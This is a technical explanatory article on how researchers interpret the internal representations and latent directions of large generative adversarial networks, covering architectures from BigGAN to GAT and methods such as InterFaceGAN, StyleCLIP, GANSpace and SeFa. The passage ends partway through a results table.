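# Interpreting the internal representations of very large generative adversarial networks

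## How large GANs turn random numbers into images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns a short list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real, and this estimate is used to train the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and tested it on handwritten digits, small faces and thumbnail photographs. Some generators in 2026 have nearly a billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and produce convincing photographs of a thousand kinds of object.

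Training sets the numbers inside a generator but does not label them. Much of the research on what these numbers do dates from 2018 to 2023. Researchers have tried to find which parts of the network correspond to something a person can name, such as a smile, a tree or the camera angle, and how to tell whether the network uses those parts. A match alone is not enough evidence. Researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to read a property such as depth from the network's features, and the probe may succeed even if the generator does not use that information. Ablation, which means switching off a part and looking at what changes in the image, is more direct evidence. Many of the early answers also came from modest networks trained on only one kind of picture, often faces, and it is not obvious that they apply to a much larger network trained on far more varied images.

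### The adversarial game

The random list is the latent code, z, and the set of all such codes is the space Z. Write G(z) for the image that the generator makes from z, and D(x) for the discriminator's estimate that image x came from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues put the whole contest into one formula:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

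The first term is an average over real images, and the second is an average over generated ones. The discriminator is trained to make the sum large by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator can affect only the second term, which it lowers by making images that score near 1. The two networks take turns training, and in the original experiments the discriminator took one step, then the generator took one.

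Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The second term is then almost flat and gives the generator very little to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. This gives a much stronger signal early on and leaves the end point of the game unchanged.

They also worked out where the game should end. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

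$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

where p_g is the distribution of generated images. Putting this back into the formula gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two are identical. So the best generator reproduces the data exactly, and the discriminator can then do no better than answer ½ every time. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real networks satisfy neither condition, and large GANs are notoriously unstable to train.

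The loss formula has no terms for age, pose, objects or layout. The generator never receives a photograph as input and learns about photographs only through the discriminator's feedback. Its internal representations may turn out to be organised in ways that people recognise, but that would be a by-product of training and is not guaranteed. This is still true of later GANs, although they have changed the details of the loss.

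### BigGAN: random numbers at several depths

The simplest generators take in z only at the first layer. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which takes in z at several layers. BigGAN makes images of a requested category and was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

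In the version for 128×128-pixel images, z has 120 numbers, which the network splits into six chunks of 20. A linear layer turns the first chunk and the class embedding (a learned list of numbers that represents the category) into a 4×4 grid. Each position in the grid holds a value for each of many feature channels. Each of the next five blocks doubles the grid's width and height, bringing it to 128×128. Each block also uses a new chunk of z, together with the class embedding, to set a gain and an offset for each channel. A final layer converts the channels into red, green and blue values.

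A unit is one feature channel in an intermediate layer, viewed as a map over image positions. It might be active wherever the image will contain grass, or it might follow no pattern that anyone can name. A latent direction is a vector that a researcher adds to the latent code, z, to change one property of the image. In BigGAN, the effect of a direction depends on which numbers in z it changes. The first 20 act on the 4×4 grid, while the last 20 act only in the final block, when most of the layout is already in place. The generator receives the category separately, so z mostly accounts for variation within a category.

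### StyleGAN: the spaces W, W+ and S

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, went further and took z out of the image-making layers altogether. In their network, StyleGAN, the 512 numbers of z first pass through a mapping network of eight layers, which computes a new vector w, also of 512 numbers. These vectors make up W space. The rest of the generator starts from a 4×4 grid that is the same for every image and works up to 1024×1024 pixels through 18 layers, two at each resolution. At each layer a learned linear map turns w into a "style", meaning one scale and one offset per channel. The layer applies them through adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN):

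$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here x_i is the map of channel i, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over image positions, and y_s and y_b are the scale and offset from w. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ removes the channel's previous overall strength, and the style then sets a new one. Each style therefore controls only one convolution (an operation that combines neighbouring positions across channels) before the next normalization overrides it. The network also adds random noise at every pixel after each convolution. In faces, this noise changes where individual hairs fall but not identity or pose.

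Karras and colleagues justify W by pointing to gaps in the training data. Codes in Z follow a fixed distribution, which has to cover the training images in the right proportions. If the training set contains no long-haired men, no region of Z should produce one, so the mapping from Z to image features has to bend around the missing combination, and a straight line through Z can no longer change hair length alone. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending. This is meant to improve disentanglement, the degree to which one coordinate or direction changes one property and leaves the others alone. The theory does not guarantee an improvement, but on faces W scored better than Z in the tests that Karras and colleagues devised.

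A year later, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the layer in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. StyleGAN images often contained blobs that looked like water droplets, and the blob appeared in every feature map in the generator from about 64×64 upwards. The researchers explained it as a strong local spike that dominates the statistics AdaIN uses, which lets the generator control the strength of the signal everywhere else. The droplets disappeared when they removed the normalization. The most conspicuous pattern in those feature maps had nothing to do with the content of the picture, which is a reason for caution when interpreting feature maps.

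Their replacement, StyleGAN2, drops the offset and builds the scale into the convolution itself. If θ_ijk are the convolution's weights, with i for the input channel, j for the output channel and k for the position within the filter, the layer uses

$$\theta''_{ijk} = \frac{s_i\,\theta_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}(s_i\,\theta_{ijk})^2+\epsilon}}$$

The denominator keeps each output channel at roughly constant strength, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each s_i is a style channel, a single number computed from w that scales one feature channel in one layer. The style channels of all the layers together form S space.

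Normally every layer receives the same w, but the architecture also allows a user to give each layer its own vector. *Generative AI in Industrial Machine Vision* (2024), a review, calls this extended space by its common name, W+. For the 18-layer StyleGAN, a point in W+ has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers instead of 512. Most of these points don't correspond to any z, so they never occur in ordinary training.

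### GAT: a generator made of transformer blocks

BigGAN and StyleGAN use convolutions. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, instead treat an image as a sequence of tokens, one per patch, and combine information from all of them through a mechanism called attention. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) built both the generator and the discriminator from transformers and named the design Generative Adversarial Transformers (GAT).

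In GAT the latent code has only 64 numbers. A two-layer mapping network combines it with the class label to produce w, which modulates every transformer block. The largest version, GAT-XL, has 28 blocks with 1,152 channels each. In each block, w supplies two kinds of scale and no offsets. The scale γ multiplies the normalised input channel by channel, and α multiplies the result before the block adds it to a running total. GAT-XL produces an output after every seventh block. During training the discriminator receives all four outputs, with heavy noise added to the early ones and none to the last, which gives the early blocks some direct guidance about coarse structure.

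The γ and α values are the nearest thing GAT has to style channels, but interpreting them probably requires more caution. A StyleGAN style acts on one convolution before the next normalization overrides it. A transformer block adds its output to a running sum that all later blocks take as input, so changing one scale in block 3 can still affect block 20.

GAT's generator outputs a 32×32 grid with four numbers per cell, rather than pixels. A separate network, the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), expands these 4,096 numbers into a 256×256 image with 196,608 colour values. The VAE was trained beforehand and stays frozen while GAT trains, so some of the fine texture in a GAT image comes from a network that GAT's adversarial training did not change.

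Like older GANs, GAT generates an image in a single pass. Hyun and colleagues measured 0.077 seconds per image on one Titan RTX graphics card, compared with 15.3 seconds for DiT-XL, a diffusion model of similar design that refines an image over 250 steps. The single pass is also convenient for interpretation, because z and the class label determine the whole image and there is no chain of intermediate images to follow.

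### Truncation and inversion

Generators do worst on unusual images, because the training data hold few examples of them. Truncation avoids the problem by pulling latent codes towards the average, which gives cleaner but less varied images. In BigGAN this means redrawing any number in z that exceeds a chosen threshold. StyleGAN does it in W, by computing the average vector w̄ and moving each w towards it:

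$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w-\bar{w})$$

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0 every code gives the same average face. Negative values give a sort of opposite face. Karras and colleagues noticed that viewpoint, glasses, age and often gender flipped. Papers often show truncated samples (ψ = 0.7 at the coarser layers for StyleGAN's faces). Testing a latent direction only on truncated codes shows how it affects fairly typical images, but not more unusual ones.

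Inversion finds the latent code whose generated image matches a given photograph, which makes it possible to edit a real photograph with a latent direction. The usual method starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step until the output resembles the target. Karras and colleagues found that StyleGAN2's own images could be projected back into W almost perfectly, while real photographs, even those from the training set, came back with clear differences. Searching in W+ gives a closer match, but it can also match arbitrary images that should have no latent code, so Karras and colleagues searched only in W. A good match in W+ is therefore weak evidence that the generator represents what is in the photograph.

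### Two measures of images: LPIPS and FID

Researchers mostly use LPIPS to measure how close two images are. It passes both images through a trained image-recognition network and takes a weighted difference between the resulting features, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Two photographs of the same lawn can differ in nearly every pixel and still look alike, and LPIPS is meant to reflect that. Researchers use it to score inversions, and also to score ablations by comparing the images before and after they switch something off.

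Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares whole sets of images. It runs real and generated images through a classifier, InceptionV3, fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each set of features, and computes

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

from the means μ and covariances Σ of the real (r) and generated (g) features. Lower is better. The score has known blind spots. Karras and colleagues showed pairs of generators with identical FID and plainly different image quality, and suspected that the classifier attends to texture more than shape. FID also says nothing about the inside of a generator, which could improve its score while becoming harder to understand.

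### What "very large" means

The original StyleGAN generator has 26.2 million parameters. The models below are the main large ones in the literature on GANs.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 2018 | 112M | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2022 | 166M | ImageNet |
| GigaGAN (text-to-image) | 2023 | 1B | Captioned web images, such as LAION2B-en |
| GigaGAN (ImageNet version) | 2023 | 569M | ImageNet |
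| GAT-XL | 2026 (preprint 2025) | 602M | ImageNet |
| CAT-H | May 2026 | 960M | ImageNet |

*Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang et al., 2023) introduced GigaGAN, whose generator takes a written description instead of a class label. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) introduced CAT-H, which keeps most of GAT's generator and adds a penalty that holds its intermediate outputs close to the final one. CAT-H reached an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet, compared with 2.18 for GAT-XL.

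The parameter counts for BigGAN, StyleGAN-XL and the ImageNet GigaGAN come from a comparison by Hyun and colleagues. Brock and colleagues' own counts for BigGAN are 70.4 million parameters for the generator and 88.0 million for the discriminator at 128×128 pixels, and 355.7 million in total for a model they trained on 292 million images from JFT, a private Google collection. For GAT-XL and CAT-H, the table counts only the generator. GAT-XL's discriminator adds 468 million parameters and CAT-H's adds 96 million, so the two systems are almost the same size overall, but CAT-H has far more of its parameters in the generator.

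CAT-H's generator is about 37 times the size of the original StyleGAN's. It also has a different architecture and far more varied training data, so if it is harder to interpret, size may not be the reason. It is still much smaller than the largest language models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, and in some cases more than a trillion.

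## Latent directions found with labels or text

One way to look inside a generator is to search for a latent direction that controls a named property, such as a smile, a pair of glasses or the zoom of the camera. Researchers write the direction as a vector n of length 1, and edit an image by replacing its code z with z + αn, where α is the size of the step. To check the result they need a score f_k for each attribute k, usually from a classifier trained on labelled photographs. The effect of the step on attribute k is

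$$\Delta_k(z) = f_k(G(z+\alpha n)) - f_k(G(z))$$

The direction n stands for attribute A if it meets three conditions. First, Δ_A must be clearly positive when α is positive, and negative when α is negative. Second, this must hold for most of the codes the generator normally receives. Third, Δ_k must stay close to zero for every other attribute. Nobody can check the third condition completely, because scores exist only for attributes that someone has labeled.

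The usual test, re-scoring, averages Δ_k over many images. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran it on 2,000 generated faces in *InterFaceGAN*. An average can hide that a direction works very well on half the faces and not at all on the rest, so Han, Yang and Fu (2021) counted faces instead in *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search*. Their transformation accuracy is the share of faces that reach the desired label, and their disentanglement accuracy is the share that keep their old label on a second attribute. They plotted one against the other as the edit grew and measured the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect result.

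### InterFaceGAN: a boundary and its normal vector

The best-known method for finding such directions is InterFaceGAN, which Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. They worked mainly on PGGAN, an older face generator that takes in z only at its first layer, and followed these steps:

1. Train a classifier on CelebA, a labelled set of celebrity photographs, to score smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. The same network locates the eyes, nose and mouth, which gives the pose (facing left or right).
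2. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes and score them all.
3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and set aside the ambiguous ones in between.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine (SVM) to the codes of 70% of these faces. An SVM looks for the flat boundary that separates two groups with the widest margin.
5. Take n, the unit vector at right angles to the boundary, as the direction.

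The signed distance from a code to the boundary is

$$d(n,z) = n^{T}z$$

It is positive on one side (glasses, say) and negative on the other. Shen and colleagues assume that the attribute score is proportional to this distance, f(G(z)) = λnᵀz, so a step of α should raise the score by λα from any starting point. They then checked how often the boundary put a face on the correct side, in per cent:

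| Faces tested | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 held-out clear cases | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| The 480,000 other faces | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The accuracies in the first row are inflated because they cover only extreme cases. On ordinary faces, the age boundary is wrong a quarter of the time. Some of those errors may come from the classifier, which labels every middle-aged face either young or old. The 80.1% for eyeglasses is also hard to interpret. Glasses are rare in PGGAN's output, so always predicting "no glasses" would probably be accurate too.

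The edits are better evidence. Moving codes along the five directions changed the attributes both ways, and the pose direction rotated faces smoothly even though the SVM was trained only on the labels "left" and "right". However, Shen and colleagues found that edits more than roughly 5 units from a boundary no longer showed the same person. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far from a given boundary.

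### Removing a second attribute

Some of the directions overlapped, as measured by the cosine between their unit vectors, n₁ᵀn₂, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The cosine was 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses, while pose and smile had cosines within 0.10 of zero with every other direction. The attribute scores of the generated faces had similar correlations, at 0.42, 0.35 and 0.47 for the same three pairs. The 2020 version of the work reports much the same pattern in PGGAN's training photographs, where older men wear glasses more often.

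To change attribute 1 and keep attribute 2, Shen and colleagues subtract the shared part, a step they call conditional manipulation:

$$n_{1|2} = n_1 - (n_1^{T}n_2)\,n_2$$

In a two-dimensional example of this projection, the age direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the glasses direction is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0.6. A face with code (−1, −0.5) has an age distance of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −1.1 and a glasses distance of −0.5, so it is young and has no glasses. A step of 2 along the age direction leads to (0.6, 0.7), where the age distance is 0.9 and the glasses distance is 0.7, so the face is old and has glasses. The projected direction is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0). Adding twice this vector to the original code gives (0.6, −0.5), where the age distance is 0.18 and the glasses distance is still −0.5, so the face is just past the boundary into "old" and has no glasses.

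Projection also weakens the edit. Age rose by 1.28 instead of 2, because projection multiplies the effect by 1 minus the squared cosine between the two directions. At the measured cosine of 0.38 for age and glasses, about 86% of the effect would remain. Projection guarantees only that the distance to the glasses boundary stays the same. Glasses may still appear in the image if the boundary does not accurately describe when the generator draws them.

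### Age and glasses in W

This guarantee was of little use in StyleGAN's W space. Shen and colleagues found that nearly all the boundaries in W were already at right angles, so there was almost nothing to subtract, yet making a face older still tended to add glasses. In 2019 they attributed this to W sometimes encoding attributes that occur together in the training data as a single coupled style. By this explanation, StyleGAN had learned an age direction that included glasses and was almost perpendicular to the separate glasses direction. In 2020 they added another possible explanation, that linear boundaries are not very accurate in W, whose codes don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

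The two explanations are compatible. If glasses appear while the distance to the glasses boundary stays fixed, the generator can draw glasses in a way that the boundary doesn't capture. Right angles between directions therefore don't prove disentanglement. W still did better than Z in the re-scoring test and over long steps.

Han and colleagues also saw glasses appear in age edits in W after projection, and suspected that a single direction per attribute was too crude. They computed a separate direction for each face by following the gradient of a classifier's score back through the generator, then mixed it with the fixed direction. The average area under their curve rose from 0.866 with fixed directions to about 0.90. Most of the gain came from tailoring the direction of the attribute they wanted to preserve. The 100 participants in a user study were satisfied with 69.7% of these edits,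 compared with 62.1% of InterFaceGAN's. These results suggest that fixed directions are decent approximations for many faces, but that the best way to keep glasses out of an age edit depends partly on the face.

Age may involve several latent directions, since a face can age through grey hair, wrinkles or both. Naveh and Hel-Or (2022), in *Multi-Directional Subspace Editing in Style-Space*, gave each attribute a subspace with several directions. They found that smile and pose were mostly one-directional, while age and gender could vary in several ways. They also gave 1,000 generated faces independent, randomly chosen target attributes and applied all the edits at once. Good edits should have produced independent changes. With InterFaceGAN, the changes in age and glasses had a correlation of 0.600. With one direction from each of Naveh and Hel-Or's subspaces, the correlation fell to 0.363,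 still far from zero.

### StyleCLIP: words instead of labels

InterFaceGAN needs a classifier for every attribute. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu et al., 2021) replaces the classifiers with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. CLIP turns images and text into vectors, and the vectors for an image and a fitting description point in similar directions. A user can therefore ask for "a Mohawk hairstyle" without labelling any faces. *StyleCLIP* tests three methods on StyleGAN2.

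The first method adjusts one image's code in W+ to bring the generated image close to the text in CLIP's embedding space, while penalizing distance from the original code and changes to the person's identity. It takes about 98 seconds per image, and the resulting edit applies only to that image.

The second method trains a small network, the mapper, for each text prompt. Training takes 10 to 12 hours, and the mapper can then compute a suitable step for any face in 75 milliseconds. Patashnik and colleagues used it to test whether different faces need different directions. They compared the steps for many photographs and found that the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.73 ("purple hair") to 0.84 ("curly"). The steps were fairly similar across faces, though this might be expected from a single network trained on a single prompt.

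The third method looks for one direction for all images, in S space. It subtracts the CLIP vector of a neutral text ("a car") from that of the target ("a sports car"), averaging over many phrasings, to get a text direction Δt. Then it changes one style channel c at a time, by five standard deviations up and down, in 100 pairs of images, and measures how CLIP's vector for the image changes (Δi_c). The relevance of the channel is

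$$R_c = \mathbb{E}_s[\Delta i_c\cdot\Delta t]$$

The final direction moves each channel in proportion to its relevance and omits channels whose relevance has a magnitude below a threshold β. For the prompt "grey hair", a high threshold changed only the hair, while a lower one also added wrinkles and altered the shape of the face. The user can therefore set β to control how much of what usually comes with grey hair is included in the edit.

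Patashnik and colleagues evaluated StyleCLIP mostly by comparing images. They edited gender, grey hair and lipstick with several methods, using a separate classifier to match the strength of the edits. InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit sometimes changed the person's identity, while StyleCLIP's global direction left most other attributes unchanged. The global direction did less well on "Trump", where it reproduced his hair and squint but not his identity. StyleCLIP's mapper came closer. Large changes were difficult in visually diverse datasets. For example, StyleCLIP turned tigers into lions easily but was less successful at turning them into wolves.

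### CLIP2StyleGAN: finding the words as well

StyleCLIP still needs a person to think of the attribute. In *CLIP2StyleGAN*, Femiani, Mitra and colleagues (2021) tried to automate this step. They passed 70,000 face photographs through CLIP and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the resulting embeddings varied most. For each direction, they took the 100 images at each end and searched CLIP's vocabulary for matching words. The first direction mixed "kids" and "smile", so they split it into two. Finally, they inverted the example photographs into W+ and fitted a linear SVM, as InterFaceGAN does, to get a direction for StyleGAN.

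Part of the evaluation is circular because CLIP both supplied the words and scored the results. On this CLIP-based test, the "kids" edit scored 0.83, while a similar edit from a method whose directions people had named by hand scored 0.34. The "beard" edit scored lower than its counterpart (0.55 against 0.63).

The user study is more independent. Workers saw 342 pairs of images, each showing a picture before and after one of six edits, and described each difference in three words, giving 1,026 responses in all. The share of words that agreed with the automatic labels ranged from 63% (for "female, women") to 88% (for "laugh, teeth, smile"). For the "youth, children" edit it was 69%, and a quarter of the words were "mouth", apparently because the split had not completely removed the smile from that edit.

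### Biases in the data and the labels

A fitted direction can pick up correlations from the generator's training data. Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, found that PGGAN's faces with glasses were mostly older men, and those without were mostly young women. A boundary between these groups is partly a boundary between old men and young women. Their remedy was to generate a million faces and draw a sample of 1,000 in which every combination of glasses, gender, smile and age was about equally common. The direction is then just the average code with the attribute minus the average code without it. Re-scoring the glasses edit gave these changes:

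| Glasses direction in PGGAN's Z space | Glasses | Towards male | Towards older |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| InterFaceGAN with projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Balancing removed most of the side effects and kept most of the effect on glasses, so PGGAN can add glasses without changing much else. Stein's lemma implies that, for Gaussian codes, the direction most correlated with a score is also the direction in which the score rises fastest on average. InterFaceGAN's original direction is therefore probably close to the one that adds glasses fastest in PGGAN, although it also makes faces older and more male. In StyleGAN's W space at full resolution, balancing made little difference.

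The classifier can add its own biases. If it tends to label people with glasses as old, its labels will tilt the age direction towards glasses, and re-scoring with the same classifier may not reveal the problem. Han and colleagues used separate networks for editing and testing, but that helps only partly if both have learned from similarly biased photographs. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, avoided classifiers for this reason. They had people label StyleGAN2 faces before fitting the directions, then label the edited faces to measure any remaining unwanted changes.

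CLIP's biases also affect the names. Femiani and colleagues had to filter out slurs and stereotypes by hand, including professions attached to ethnic groups. For one group of portraits, CLIP scored "a picture of a csgo" (a video game) higher than "a picture of a male". The researchers could turn "csgo" into a StyleGAN edit, but the association comes from CLIP's web data and is not evidence that StyleGAN has learned anything about video games.

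### Does the generator use the direction?

A fitted boundary works like a probe, so the earlier caution about probes applies to it too. CLIP2StyleGAN fits a boundary to about 200 points in a W+ space of 9,216 dimensions, where a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, even groups chosen at random. Measuring accuracy on held-out data, as InterFaceGAN does, rules out this kind of accident, but a direction that predicts an attribute may still not control it. Suppose two coordinates of w usually rise and fall together, and the generator uses only the first to draw glasses. A classifier could predict glasses well from the second coordinate, but changing that coordinate alone would not add or remove them. This cannot happen in the same way in Z, because its coordinates are independent.

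Researchers can test whether the generator responds to a direction by moving along it, and the main directions described here do change the image. StyleCLIP's global method has the advantage of not depending on a boundary, because it builds its direction from the measured effects of changing each channel. Han and colleagues also averaged their per-face gradients, which follow the generator's response, and found that the resulting directions worked about as well for editing as InterFaceGAN's. This suggests that the fitted boundaries mostly captured something the generator responds to.

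Finding a direction that changes age or glasses does not by itself show that the generator has a single internal variable for that attribute. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 faulty PGGAN images by hand and fitted the usual boundary between good and bad images. Moving latent codes towards the good side repaired some of the faults. PGGAN is unlikely to have learned a separate variable for its own mistakes. The direction more probably moves codes back to a region where the generator works well, much as truncation does.

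## Latent directions found without labels

A search that starts from labels or text can find only what someone thought to look for. In 2020 several groups published methods that reverse the order. An algorithm proposes a list of directions, then a person looks at how each one changes the image and names it. Without labels, the algorithm cannot judge directions by their meaning, so it ranks them by something measurable, such as how much the codes vary along a direction or how fast the image changes. Only some of the top-ranked directions match concepts people have words for.

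### GANSpace: where the codes vary most

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) assumed in *GANSpace* that a direction is important if the generator's codes or early features vary a lot along it. They found these directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which lists directions from most to least variation, each at right angles to those before it.

StyleGAN needs only three steps:

1. Draw a million random codes z and pass them through the mapping network to get a million vectors w.
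2. Run PCA on these vectors. The components become the columns of a matrix V.
3. Edit an image by replacing w with w + Vx, where x lists how far to move along each component.

Running PCA on w vectors takes about two minutes on a good desktop computer. PCA can find meaningful directions in W because the mapping network has stretched some directions and squeezed others. It would be pointless on z, which is equally spread out in every direction. GAT also computes a w, so the same method can be used on it.

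BigGAN has no W space. For BigGAN, Härkönen and colleagues kept the category fixed and ran PCA on y, the output of the first linear layer. This gives components in the space of features, and they still had to find the matching directions in z. Each sample j has a coordinate along component k, namely x_j^k = v_kᵀ(y_j − μ), where μ is the average of y. A regression then finds the latent vector u_k that best predicts the codes from these coordinates:

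$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \lVert u\,x_j^k - z_j\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_j x_j^k z_j}{\sum_j (x_j^k)^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the second expression, which is a weighted sum of random codes. Codes whose features lie far out along component k get large positive weights, those at the opposite end get negative weights, and variation unrelated to the component cancels out.

The first components often mix several attributes. In StyleGAN2's faces, the second turns the head and changes gender. Härkönen and colleagues separated some of these mixtures by giving the edited w to only some layers and the original w to the rest. Applying the second component to just the first three layers turned the head with much less change in gender. Another component changed lighting, age and hairstyle together, and leaving out the first five layers gave a cleaner change of lighting. BigGAN has no built-in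 layer-by-layer control, but its blocks take in z separately, so a user can change the input to only some of them. Härkönen and colleagues judged the results useful but more entangled than StyleGAN's.

They also compared principal components with random directions, using StyleGAN2's cat images. When they fixed the first eight coordinates and randomised the other 504, the pose and camera stayed roughly constant while the cat and background changed. Randomising only the first eight did the reverse. With random axes, fixing eight coordinates preserved almost nothing, and randomising eight changed almost nothing. The method guarantees part of this contrast, because eight random axes out of 512 carry about 1.6% of the variance on average, while PCA picks the eight that carry the most. The separation of pose from appearance is more interesting because nothing in PCA requires it, but the only evidence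 for it is example images, without scores.

Some directions worked only on certain images. The "wrinkles" edit aged adults but did nothing noticeable to a child's face, and makeup edits had little effect on men. Making a car sportier also tended to put it on an open road. Härkönen and colleagues suspected this came from marketing photographs in the training data.

### SeFa: what the first layer amplifies most

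Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, dispensed with sampling altogether. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the first layer that acts on the latent code. This layer computes y = Az + b, where A is a matrix of trained weights and b is a constant. If an edit moves z by αn, the output becomes

$$A(z+\alpha n)+b = y + \alpha A n$$

The shift αAn is the same for every starting image. Shen and Zhou take a direction to be important if it makes this shift as large as possible for a step of a given size. They therefore maximise ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn over all vectors n of length 1. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for the length condition and setting the derivative to zero gives

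$$A^{T}A\,n = \lambda n$$

So n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA, a vector that the matrix scales without turning. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ gives ‖An‖² = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The best direction at right angles to that one is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, and so on.

Here is an example with two latent numbers:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{T}A=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

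The eigenvalues solve (5 − λ)² − 16 = 0, so they are 9 and 1. The eigenvector for 9 is (1, 1)/√2, and A maps it to (3, 3)/√2, which has length 3. The eigenvector for 1 is (1, −1)/√2, and A leaves its length at 1. Changing both numbers together moves the features three times as far as changing them in opposite directions. Changing the first number alone gives (2, 1), which has length about 2.24. SeFa would rank (1, 1)/√2 first.

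In StyleGAN, A is the linear map from w to the styles. To cover several layers, Shen and Zhou stack the layers' matrices vertically. The whole computation takes less than a second and generates no images.

SeFa and GANSpace are closely related. *OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace is PCA on sampled codes. For BigGAN's first layer, the two methods find nearly the same directions. If the numbers in z are independent and equally variable, the covariance of y is proportional to AAᵀ, and GANSpace's regression maps its components back to the eigenvectors of AᵀA. In StyleGAN the directions can differ. GANSpace favours directions in which w varies, while SeFa favours those to which the styles respond strongly, even if w varies little along them. SeFa also ignores later layers, which might undo a large shift in the first.

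Ten annotators judged the top 50 SeFa directions for each of three groups of layers, on five datasets. In the first two layers, they found 9 to 15 of the 50 meaningful, depending on the dataset. From the seventh layer on, they found 34 to 50 meaningful, although only 15 to 48 obviously changed the image.

Shen and Zhou also ran the re-scoring test on PGGAN's faces. SeFa's pose direction raised the pose score by 0.51, compared with 0.53 for InterFaceGAN, which had used labels. SeFa's gender direction was almost as strong as InterFaceGAN's (0.55 against 0.59) but also raised the age score by 0.46, against 0.20. SeFa had no separate direction for eyeglasses. Its best candidate, the gender direction, raised the glasses score by 0.09, compared with 0.24 for InterFaceGAN. Glasses occupy a small part of the picture, though they are an obvious concept to a person. According to Shen and Zhou, SeFa's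 criterion does not pick them out because adding glasses is not a large variation.

### Directions that a network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, used distinctness instead of size. They reasoned that if a second network can look at an image before and after an edit and recognise which direction produced the change, the directions probably don't interfere with one another. They trained the directions and this second network, the reconstructor, together:

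1. Start with K candidate directions n₁ to n_K.
2. Draw a random code z, a direction number k and a step ε between −6 and 6.
3. Generate the images G(z) and G(z + εn_k).
4. Give both images to the reconstructor, which predicts k and ε.
5. Adjust the reconstructor and the directions to reduce the error, leaving the generator unchanged.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\big[L_{cl}(k,\hat k)+0.25\,|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon|\big]$$

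where the hats mark predictions and L_cl is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification. The second term rules out a shortcut. A direction that turns every image into the same picture is very easy to recognise, but the picture then gives no clue to how large the step was.

The directions can be at any angle to one another unless the user requires right angles. This flexibility is useful because real attributes need not be perpendicular. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) gives this flexibility as the reason for choosing the method over GANSpace and SeFa.

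Voynov and Babenko asked eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision to rate each direction. A direction counted as interpretable if it worked consistently across ten random images and changed a single factor that was easy to name. The table shows the average share of directions rated interpretable.

| Directions | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces (PGGAN) | ImageNet (BigGAN) |
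|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Single coordinates of z | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
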